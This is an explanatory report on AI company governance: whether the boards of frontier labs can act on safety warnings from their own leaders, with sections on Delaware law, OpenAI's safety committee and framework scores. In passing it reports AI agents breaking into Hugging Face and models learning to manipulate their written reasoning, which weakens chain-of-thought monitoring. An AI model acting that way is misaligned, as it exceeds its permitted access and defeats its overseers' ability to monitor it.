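# Can an AI company's board oversee safety concerns raised by its own chief executive and senior leaders?

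## What does it mean for a chief executive to raise a safety concern with the board?

Frontier AI companies, also called labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A chief executive runs each lab day to day and answers to a board of directors, either the lab's own or a parent company's.

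In recent years, some of the most senior people at AI companies have warned that their own company's work, safeguards or leadership creates a serious safety risk. A few warned their directors privately, while others published their warnings or gave them in speeches. Either way, the directors have to decide how to respond, because they are normally the only people inside the company who can overrule the chief executive.

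### The board and the people it oversees

Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, the board directs the company's business and affairs unless the charter, the company's founding document, provides otherwise. Normally, more than half of the board must attend a meeting, and a majority of the directors present must approve a decision. One worried director can ask questions, argue and resign, but cannot stop a product launch alone.

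Directors leave the daily running of the company to managers. They guide strategy, approve large spending, review how the company handles risk, and choose the chief executive. The best-known international guidance on the board's role comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its non-binding principles, which members adopted in June 2023 and G20 leaders endorsed that September, recommend that the board select the chief executive, monitor that person's performance and, when necessary, find a replacement. Delaware law is looser and lets a company's bylaws or board decide how officers are chosen. Shareholders can usually vote directors out, but some labs have deliberately changed that arrangement. At Anthropic, for instance, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects part of the board.

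A board committee consists of one or more directors to whom the board assigns a particular job. Delaware law lets the board or the bylaws give a committee nearly all of the board's powers. The most relevant example here is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the safety of the company's models. The OECD advises that committees have the information they need, proper funding and the freedom to hire outside experts, and that the full board remain responsible for their decisions.

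An independent director is a board member who does not work for the company and has no tie to it or its managers that could sway their judgment. The usual tests cover salaries, business relationships and family connections. Passing them shows only that certain known reasons for bias are absent. The OECD makes a similar point in suggesting that positive examples be added of the qualities that make a director independent in practice.

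Labs also have safety frameworks, which most companies lack. These are published rules on which model capabilities count as dangerous and which safeguards they require. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to add safeguards as its models reach set thresholds of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework. In outline, staff test a new model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, and the company must add stronger protections if the result is above the threshold. This gives directors a valuable written standard to hold managers to, but the company itself wrote it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that such commitments should grow into "widely mandated safety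 bars", enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

### A manager who states the risk himself

Corporate oversight developed largely to deal with managers who have a reason to make things look better than they are. The OECD recommends that independent directors handle questions where managers' interests may differ from the company's, such as pay, takeovers and the audit. It also recommends giving the internal auditor, who checks the company's controls, direct access to the board, and giving employees a confidential way to report misconduct. All of these measures help bad news reach the board even when a manager would rather withhold it.

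An AI company's chief executive may warn about the technology's dangers while continuing to build it. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that companies need to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely, but in the same passage he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for more caution at a conference in November 2026. At the same event, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the company's investments in custom chips and data centres, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (2026). As Umoh writes in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, at some point a warning has to lead to a decision about what the company will do differently.

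Such a warning makes two claims: that the danger is grave, and that the company should carry on anyway, at a pace the chief executive thinks right. Amodei argues openly for the second claim. He fears that authoritarian states would otherwise build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think otherwise. He may be right about all of this, but the second claim is the business decision that a board exists to check. Directors who admire a chief executive's frankness about the danger may find it harder to question his plan to continue.

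A board also has to weigh what its chief executive stands to gain. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei called for a slower race while his company was winning it, and while it was preparing to sell shares to the public and talking of a market worth $30 trillion. When Altman spoke in November, Anthropic expected to start trading on the Nasdaq the next day. It is hard to say whether such a stake encourages or discourages warnings. Talk of catastrophe might frighten investors, or it might advertise how powerful the product is and invite rules that a leading company can afford more easily than its rivals can. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. OpenAI ruled out a share listing in 2026 and cited safety concerns, a choice with a real cost. A board probably cannot settle whether its chief executive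 is sincere and doesn't need to, but it does need to remember that he has an interest in which remedy the company adopts.

The harder problem is getting evidence. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, observes that for now the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Directors are better placed than the public, though perhaps not by much. The OECD notes that directors from outside management do not typically see what key managers see. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them. That rule is sensible, since no board could re-run every test, but it also makes it easy for directors to accept the chief executive's account without investigating further.

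That account may also leave things out without anyone intending to deceive. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told OpenAI's oversight bodies that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else", and that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. The three had just lost their jobs at OpenAI and were defending their own conduct, so directors should investigate the claim about fear before accepting it. It is hard to dispute that safety staff see risks first, because a chief executive hears about a failed safeguard through a chain of other people.

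### Warnings about the world, the controls and a colleague

"AI is dangerous" and "our chief executive misleads us" are both safety concerns in the broad sense, but a board would check them differently.

Some warnings are about the world at large. Compton and Lachter (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*, reported that Altman and Amodei told world leaders at the United Nations in September 2026 that AI could outpace humanity's ability to control it. Company records cannot prove this forecast, but parts of it rest on company data. One common argument for it is that AI systems are speeding up the research that produces their successors, which a lab can measure. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August 2026, while more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents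 four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. Directors can ask for such figures every month and see whether they support the warning.

When a chief executive raises a safety concern, the directors would have to find out how much their own company adds to the danger and what it could usefully do alone. The second question tends to be overlooked. A chief executive can be extremely worried about the future and still give the board nothing to vote on, if the proposed limits depend on rivals or governments agreeing to them.

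Other warnings are about the company's controls. In September 2026, for example, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". This method involves reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, to catch bad intentions before the model acts on them. Pachocki describes it as OpenAI's primary bet for checking whether its training has made a model safe. He gives three causes for the decline. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which the company has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down.

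A board that received this warning would want to know how far the method has weakened and on which tests, which training or release decisions still depend on it, and what would replace it. It would also want to know whether the safety framework still assumes the method works as well as it once did. Of the three kinds of warning, this one should be the easiest to check because nearly all of the evidence is inside the company, although the people best able to explain the results are often those who built the safeguard.

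Two months after Pachocki's essay, Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* (2026) reported Brockman as saying that the same method *may become* less effective. This is softer than the essay's wording, though the phrase could be the reporter's. A director who had read both would still have good reason to ask whether the method has already become less effective, and to ask for the measurements.

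Employees further down the company also raise concerns about controls. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* relays a report, based on five unnamed sources, that OpenAI staff warned both management and the board about weak internal security before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. OpenAI responded that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate, restricted code repositories.

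Finally, an executive may warn the board about a colleague. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote a memo to its board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever confirmed this in court testimony, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026); Altman rejects the description. The board can assess such a warning without a theory of AI, but it has to establish who said what to whom, compare that with the written record, hear the accused, and consider what the accuser might gain. The independent directors asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Because an accuser chooses which documents to provide, somebody also has to look for the ones he left out.

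The directors would also need to know whether the alleged dishonesty involved safety. If it did, the problem goes well beyond one person's conduct, because a board learns much of what it knows about the company's controls from the chief executive. Directors who doubt his word have to re-examine his earlier reassurances and warnings.

### Five tests of effective oversight

Oversight of an executive's warning works only if the directors pass five tests:

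1. **Information.** They get the evidence behind the warning, including the parts that do not suit the person who gives it.
2. **Understanding.** They can tell what the evidence means and how uncertain it is.
3. **Independence.** They do not depend on the person who supplies the information, for money, position or judgment.
4. **Power.** They can change what the company does, by delaying a model, ordering an inquiry or replacing an executive.
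5. **Use.** They reach a decision on the warning and see that managers carry it out.

The OECD's principles, which apply to companies of every kind, include close counterparts to the first four. Each is harder to apply at an AI lab, for specific reasons. To keep boards informed, the OECD recommends direct access to people such as the internal auditor and the head of risk, and outside advice at the company's expense. At a lab, the board would also need direct access to the researchers who run the safety tests, and that access would help only if those researchers felt free to answer.

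Understanding is an awkward standard to set for a board because the experts themselves fall short of it. Pachocki writes that the results of large training runs become harder to interpret as the systems grow more capable, and Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". Directors can't reasonably be expected to know more than the chief scientist, but they can learn how a given test might mislead. The OECD already gives boards similar advice, which is to know the shortcomings of any complex risk model their company relies on.

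Paul Christiano, who worked on OpenAI's technical staff from 2017 to 2021, joined its nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. He clearly has the technical background, but on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm he is an observer without a vote. Raj reported, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, that Christiano immediately said the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. By November he was estimating a chance of perhaps 20 percent that misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally within a year. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, thought that Christiano undercut his message by staying on the board. That conclusion seems hasty, since board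 members are among the few people who can act on such a belief. But his staying does mean that the other directors now have a colleague's warning to examine as well as the executives', and they should scrutinize it just as closely.

Independence usually means having no financial ties to management. A director who owns no shares and draws no salary may still depend on the chief executive alone to explain the technology, and will then tend to be as worried or as calm as the chief executive is. This is why the test covers judgment as well as financial ties.

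The law gives a board nearly all the authority in a company by default, but the board may not use it. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023 and he was soon back in his post, so directors elsewhere know that acting on a warning can be risky. A board that investigates a warning, finds it overstated and records its reasons has used its authority, even though it halts nothing. It fails to do so if it merely thanks the chief executive and keeps the release schedule without asking whether it should change.

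## What can the boards of the main AI companies decide about safety?

By default, a majority of a Delaware company's directors can hold back a model or dismiss the chief executive. The arrangements at the main labs are more complicated. OpenAI gave final authority over safety to a committee of a separate nonprofit board, and Anthropic lets outside trustees choose some of its directors. Google DeepMind is part of a much larger company, and the directors of Meta and xAI must oversee a founder who is also the chief executive.

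### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and the company it controls, OpenAI Group, which builds and sells the models. The company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI adopted this structure on 28 October 2025, after long talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. Both agreed not to object if OpenAI accepted certain conditions. The California Attorney General (2025) recorded his conditions in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists mostly similar ones.

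The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or issue new shares with voting rights in board elections.

Other shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Not For Private Gain is a campaign by advocacy groups that fought OpenAI's original restructuring plan. The Foundation held 26 percent of the company when the deal closed. If those shares count in such a vote and the Foundation opposes the removal, about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to favour it. The Foundation would then pick the replacement, so investors who managed to remove a cautious director could not install a more compliant one.

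The company's directors can balance its mission against profit on most questions, but under its charter they may consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest." The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity.

If Altman told the directors that a new model was dangerous, the rule would bar them from citing lost revenue as a reason not to delay it. They could still argue that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead and leave humanity worse off. An outsider would struggle to tell which reason had really persuaded a director.

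It is also unclear which decisions the rule covers. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security", as Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out in a review of how the company had kept its promises. The rule surely covers releasing a model that can break into computer systems, but it might not cover setting a schedule for the next training run or lobbying against a safety law.

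### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its leaders (OpenAI, 2024). He left the committee that September, and a board resolution the same month set out the committee's current authority.

The committee is now part of the Foundation's board and oversees how the company keeps its models safe and secure during development and deployment. The memorandum requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on model safety and security. The committee can also require protective measures, including halting a release, even when the applicable risk thresholds would allow the release.

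The clause about thresholds lets the committee act on an executive's warning before any test has confirmed it, including a warning that the tests themselves have stopped working. Without the clause, managers could answer the committee's concerns by showing that the model had scored below a threshold the company itself had set.

There is some evidence that the committee uses its authority. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said its requests for more information before a final review had also caused delays on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, adds that Kolter described no pushback from the company. This is a good sign, and more than the public knows about any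 other lab's directors. However, it is the chair's own account, and it does not name the models or give the reasons for the delays or their length.

Kolter has broad formal access to information. As chair, he must sit on the Foundation's board and not on the company's, but he may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they are given about safety. But what he learns this way depends on what managers choose to tell those directors. If managers don't tell them about a failed safeguard, Kolter won't learn about it through this access.

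The Foundation can also ask for reasonable access to the company's research, models and employees, free of charge. If they disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. A committee that doubted a chief executive's account could use this access to question the researchers itself.

However, the committee's members are part-time directors with limited time to do the questioning themselves. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It also cites testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". The campaign is a critic of OpenAI, and the company may well lend the committee staff without announcing it. But borrowed staff would be less useful for checking a warning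 about the chief executive, because they would return to working for him afterwards.

The memorandum is most explicit about releases, which come late in a model's development. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A veto over releases could not have prevented that. The committee's remit includes model development, and "mitigation measures" is a broad phrase, so the committee may also be able to stop a training run or an internal test. Outsiders cannot check this because neither the 2024 resolution nor the contract with the company is public.

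### Who sits on OpenAI's committee

In November 2025 the committee had four members, according to Fortune (2025). Kolter sat only on the Foundation's board. The other three also sat on the company's board, among them Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command. Christiano joined on 9 September 2026, believing that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion" (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). If nobody else has joined or left, the committee has five members, three of whom are also directors of the company they oversee.

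The overlap between the full boards is larger. OpenAI's *Our structure* named eight Foundation directors in the summer of 2026, and all but Kolter also served on the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run businesses that are OpenAI customers, then joined both boards. Adding Christiano would give the Foundation eleven directors, nine of whom, including Altman, also sit on the company's board.

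OpenAI defends the overlap between the two boards as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The argument has some merit, because directors who attend the company's meetings know its plans and its people, and a manager could easily play two boards off against each other if they barely spoke. But if the Foundation had to remove the company's directors for ignoring a warning, most of those voting would be deciding whether to remove themselves. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties from the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

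The Foundation also has a financial stake in the company, worth about $130 billion at closing. It will receive significantly more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. Not For Private Gain argues that this gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed, which could bias the committee's judgment about releases. The directors would not personally receive the gains, so their incentive is probably weaker than the one stock options give an executive. It is still a strange position for a safety overseer, because the charity can do more good as the company it may have to slow down becomes more valuable.

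The two attorneys general anticipated the problem of overlap and gave OpenAI a year to reduce it. Delaware required the Foundation to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not sit on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano appear to meet this requirement. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining both boards, but when the OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment, it made him a non-voting observer at the company.

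California's condition is harder to judge because the word "current" is ambiguous. The memorandum requires at least one "current" Foundation director, besides the chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano counts if "current" means anyone who is a director when the year ends. He does not count if it means someone who was already a director in October 2025, in which case one of the existing directors should have left the company's board. OpenAI's own description tends to support the latter reading, since it said a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving there exclusively.

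Christiano's arrival made a small practical difference. It gave the Foundation another director without a vote at the company, but it did not reduce the number of people who sit on both boards.

### Anthropic's directors and trustees

Anthropic has one board and no controlling nonprofit. Unusually, it also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees pick some of the directors. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it planned for the trustees to eventually pick a majority of the board. It also allowed shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agreed. The trustees influence the company mainly through the directors they pick, so a trustee who takes a warning seriously has to persuade a director to act on it.

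The trustees also receive information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the policy, received one report on what a new model could do and another on its safeguards. They made the decisions, then shared them with the board and the trust. Before a model went into use, the trustees also received the safeguards report and comments from reviewers inside and outside the company. The board had to approve changes to the policy.

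Under these rules the trustees saw the evidence before the release, when it was still useful, but the chief executive was still one of the two people who decided. If Amodei concluded that a model was too dangerous, he could hold it back without asking anyone. If another executive thought Amodei was releasing a dangerous model, the directors would receive reports under the policy but had no decision to make about that model. They would have had to use their general authority over the company. That authority is legally sufficient, but using it makes any intervention look like a vote of no confidence.

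Anthropic replaced these rules with version 3 of the policy in February 2026. The new version no longer commits the company to pause on its own when its safeguards fall short. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic published extensive reasons for the change, more than some of its rivals did when they revised their frameworks. But a written promise to pause is most valuable to a board when managers would prefer not to keep it. Without one, a director who wants to pause has to make the whole case for it against executives who know the technology better.

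### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, so Alphabet's board is the one that could overrule its leaders. That board also oversees a search engine, an advertising business and a cloud division. A safety warning from the head of Google DeepMind would normally pass through Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and Alphabet, before reaching any outside director. Google DeepMind's published framework does little to explain what would happen next, because it refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the shareholder votes, and directors know they serve with the founders' consent.

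Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, is its chief executive and board chair, and he controls most of the shareholder votes. The directors have the legal authority to stop a release or dismiss him, but he could then vote them out. Meta's framework commits the company to stop developing a model if its protections fail, but only where the model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes the framework describes. Managers could avoid this commitment fairly easily by pointing to a rival's model that is just as dangerous.

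xAI's founder, Elon Musk, is also its chief executive. In its framework the company says that it "may" temporarily shut down a system under certain conditions, and Stelling and colleagues found no structured way for risk reports to reach senior management or the board. The framework became looser during 2025. An early version committed xAI to having outside specialists attack its safeguards in order to test them, and the August version dropped this. In several places "would" also became "may".

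Zuckerberg and Musk control their companies, so either could slow down work he decided had become too dangerous without persuading a reluctant board. Warnings are harder to act on when they come from someone else, or when the founder describes a grave danger and carries on regardless. The directors can then question him, record their objections, resign or vote against him, but he can use his control to overturn their vote.

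### How the written commitments compare

Stelling and colleagues, who work with the research group SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. They adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Companies could score from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent on each criterion. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher first scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed every score for consistency.

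OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver each scored 90 percent on oversight by a board-level risk committee. Anthropic scored 25 percent because its board approved the policy and received reports but had no designated risk committee. The other nine companies scored 10 percent or below. The median score for risk governance overall was 20 percent.

The results for the five main labs were as follows:

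| Company | Board risk committee | Oversight body outside the board | Internal audit | External audit | Risk governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 35% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% | 75% | 49% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or below | 10% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Meta | 10% or below | 0% | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| xAI | 10% or below | 0% | 10% | 10% | 16% |

OpenAI earned its 90 percent because its framework lets the committee demand reports from management and lets the board reverse management's decisions. But the framework also lets management decide without the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI staff who review the safety evidence. The committee might then receive a decision without an independent staff opinion.

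These figures measure what companies have promised in one document, not what they do, and Stelling and colleagues are careful to distinguish the two. A company might do more or less than it publishes. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the safety report that its framework had led people to expect. The scores also do not measure how well a committee works, so OpenAI's 90 percent does not show whether its directors understand what they read.

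OpenAI's score of zero for an oversight body outside the board illustrates the limits of the method. The Foundation is such a body, but OpenAI last revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, and as of September 2026 the text still did not mention the two separate boards. It also omitted the committee's power to halt a release that the thresholds would permit. An employee who consulted the framework to find out who could act on a warning would get an outdated answer.

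Several of the frameworks changed during or after the study. xAI and Google DeepMind revised theirs while it was under way, and the scores take account of those revisions. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, not version 3. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with new rules in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework, in part because it applies mostly to models the company releases to outsiders. OpenAI faces penalties under California law if it violates this narrower document. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would update the Preparedness Framework as well.

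The low scores for governance are harder to excuse than those for measuring risk. Nobody yet knows how to reliably estimate the chance that a model will escape human control, but banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors. A company that adopted the best governance practices found among the twelve would score 75 percent, nearly four times the median. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap may simply be a failure to adopt existing methods. They add that companies outside the leading group may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

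### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the US president, Donald Trump, and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The six were Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Brockman for OpenAI, and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the one-page accord as voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

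The signatories of the "super intelligence" accord committed their companies to four layers of control. Each company is to monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. An internal team is to check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator is to check it again. An independent committee of the company's board is to oversee the process. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that this committee is to receive the findings of both the internal and the external reviewers and ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

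Both sets of reviewers report to the committee, so if the chief executive warned the directors that a safeguard was failing, they could compare the warning with two other accounts. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not create a common auditor or specify a testing method, and it leaves the companies to develop shared standards at regular meetings. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor without breaking the accord, which would make that auditor's account less useful to the directors.

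OpenAI already had a committee of roughly this kind. It belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's, so it may not strictly be the committee that Brockman promised. But it can halt a release, while the accord's committee, as reported, oversees, receives reports and sees that problems are fixed, with no stated power to halt one. The other five signatories were further from having such a committee. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic had no designated risk committee, and Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Nvidia each scored 10 percent or below on that criterion.

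An independent committee's power would also vary by company. At Meta, Zuckerberg signed a promise to let independent directors oversee the company's safeguards, but he kept enough votes to replace those directors.

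## What does the law ask of directors who have been warned?

Directors who can stop a dangerous model do not always have a legal duty to do so. Under Delaware law, which applies to both OpenAI and Anthropic, directors are expected to stay informed about the company's central risks, respond honestly to signs of trouble, and never knowingly let the company break the law. Courts rarely hold them liable for an honest decision that turned out badly.

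### The business judgment rule

When shareholders challenge a board's decision, Delaware judges presume that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. This presumption is called the business judgment rule. Shareholders can overcome it by showing, for example, that most of the directors stood to gain personally or were grossly negligent in gathering the facts. Otherwise the court upholds any decision that has a rational business purpose, even one the judge thinks unwise.

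Most Delaware companies also have a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. The clause cannot cover disloyalty or bad faith, so shareholders who want money from a director usually have to prove one of those.

The business judgment rule protects a board that delays a model after a warning and loses billions in sales, as well as one that considers the same warning and releases the model. It even protects a conscious decision to do nothing. But directors who receive a warning and never discuss it have made no decision for the rule to protect, and shareholders may then accuse them of failing in their duty of oversight.

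### The duty of oversight

The duty comes from *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million after investigations into illegal payments to doctors. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has adequate reporting systems. Those systems should give managers and the board timely, accurate information about both legal compliance and business performance (quoted in McLaughlin and McGovern 2020). Allen also wrote that claims for breach of this duty are possibly the hardest to win in corporate law. Defendants have quoted him ever since (Allen Matkins, *Caremark Claims And California*, 2018).

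Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed the duty and held that directors breach it if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or if they have one but consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring warning signs. Either way, shareholders must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The court treated such a failure as disloyalty, so the charter clause on carelessness does not excuse it. The directors, whose bank had failed to report suspicious transactions, won because the bank had a reasonable reporting system.

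For years almost every such claim failed. An exception was the suit by shareholders of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products killed three people. In the year before the outbreak, managers received ten reports of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, that allegedly never reached the board. The board's minutes for that year did not mention the reports, according to VanHofwegen's summary of the case, *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Delaware's chief justice, Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, reversed a lower court's dismissal and let the suit proceed.

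Blue Bell's managers reported to the board on operations but decided for themselves whether to mention food safety. The court held that this was not enough for a risk so central to the business, as a JD Supra commentary explains. Directors have wide discretion over how to monitor such a risk, but they must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable system at board level, according to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Director Oversight Obligation* (2019).

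A frontier AI company would struggle to argue that model safety is less central to its business than food safety was to Blue Bell's. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI* reports that Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. If the committee meets and receives regular reports, a claim that the company had no system at all for monitoring safety would probably fail. The law barely addresses whether two part-time directors can understand those reports.

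The 2021 Boeing decision comes closest to a case about an executive's warning. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no regular process for monitoring aircraft safety. They also alleged that the directors treated the first crash as a public relations problem and accepted managers' assurances that the plane was safe. The Court of Chancery let both claims proceed. The directors settled for $237.5 million, paid by insurers, so no court decided whether they had acted in bad faith.

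Boeing's managers reassured its directors, who could at least argue that nobody had told them the plane was unsafe. An AI company's directors would be in a weaker position in this respect if their own chief executive had warned them in writing.

In 2023 the same court extended the duty to officers, the senior managers who run a company. Shareholders had accused the head of human resources at McDonald's of ignoring widespread sexual harassment. The court held that officers must watch for trouble within their own areas and report serious warning signs upwards. A chief scientist who learns that an important safeguard is failing may therefore have a legal duty to tell the chief executive or the board. Weeks later the judge dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors because they had responded to the problem, and the duty requires only an honest attempt to fix it.

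### Business risks and legal violations

In 2009 the Court of Chancery held that the duty of oversight does not make directors personally liable for misjudging a business risk. It dismissed a claim by Citigroup shareholders that the bank's directors had ignored clear signs that the market for risky home loans was collapsing. Allen's original standard had mentioned business performance as well as legal compliance, but nearly all the oversight claims that have succeeded since then involved a company that was allegedly breaking the law.

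Hackers hid malicious code in a product made by SolarWinds, a software company, and used it to reach thousands of customers. Shareholders sued the directors, alleging that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. In 2022 the court accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the company but dismissed the claim, partly because the shareholders had not shown that the company broke any law.

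A warning that a model might escape human control could be treated the same way, since no general law forbids companies from building such a model. AI safety statutes have begun to change this. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must address catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about these risks and requires an internal channel for staff to report dangers anonymously.

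The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for a company worth hundreds of billions. A violation could have a greater effect on directors, because Delaware law does not allow them to knowingly break the law, even for profit. If a chief executive warned that releasing a model would violate the published framework, directors who approved the release anyway could no longer call the release a business risk.

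However, the company can revise its framework if it publishes the change and a justification. A board that wanted to release a model could therefore weaken the rule first and comply with the weaker version. The EU's AI Act is harder to avoid this way because it directly requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. It allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

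### Relying on officers and experts

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporate law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees and board committees. They can also rely on outside experts if they reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care.

The Delaware Supreme Court listed the limits of this protection in *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about an executive's severance pay at Disney. Directors lose the protection if they did not rely on the expert, if they had no good reason to think the expert competent, or if the problem was so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised.

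An executive's warning complicates the board's reliance on its officers' advice, because that advice may conflict. Suppose the chief executive calls a model dangerous and the head of research considers it safe. The directors can rely on either view if they have an honest reason for preferring it, but they cannot choose one just because it allows the release. If the chief executive warns of the danger and recommends the release in the same memo, the directors may legally accept both the warning and the recommendation.

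### Who can sue

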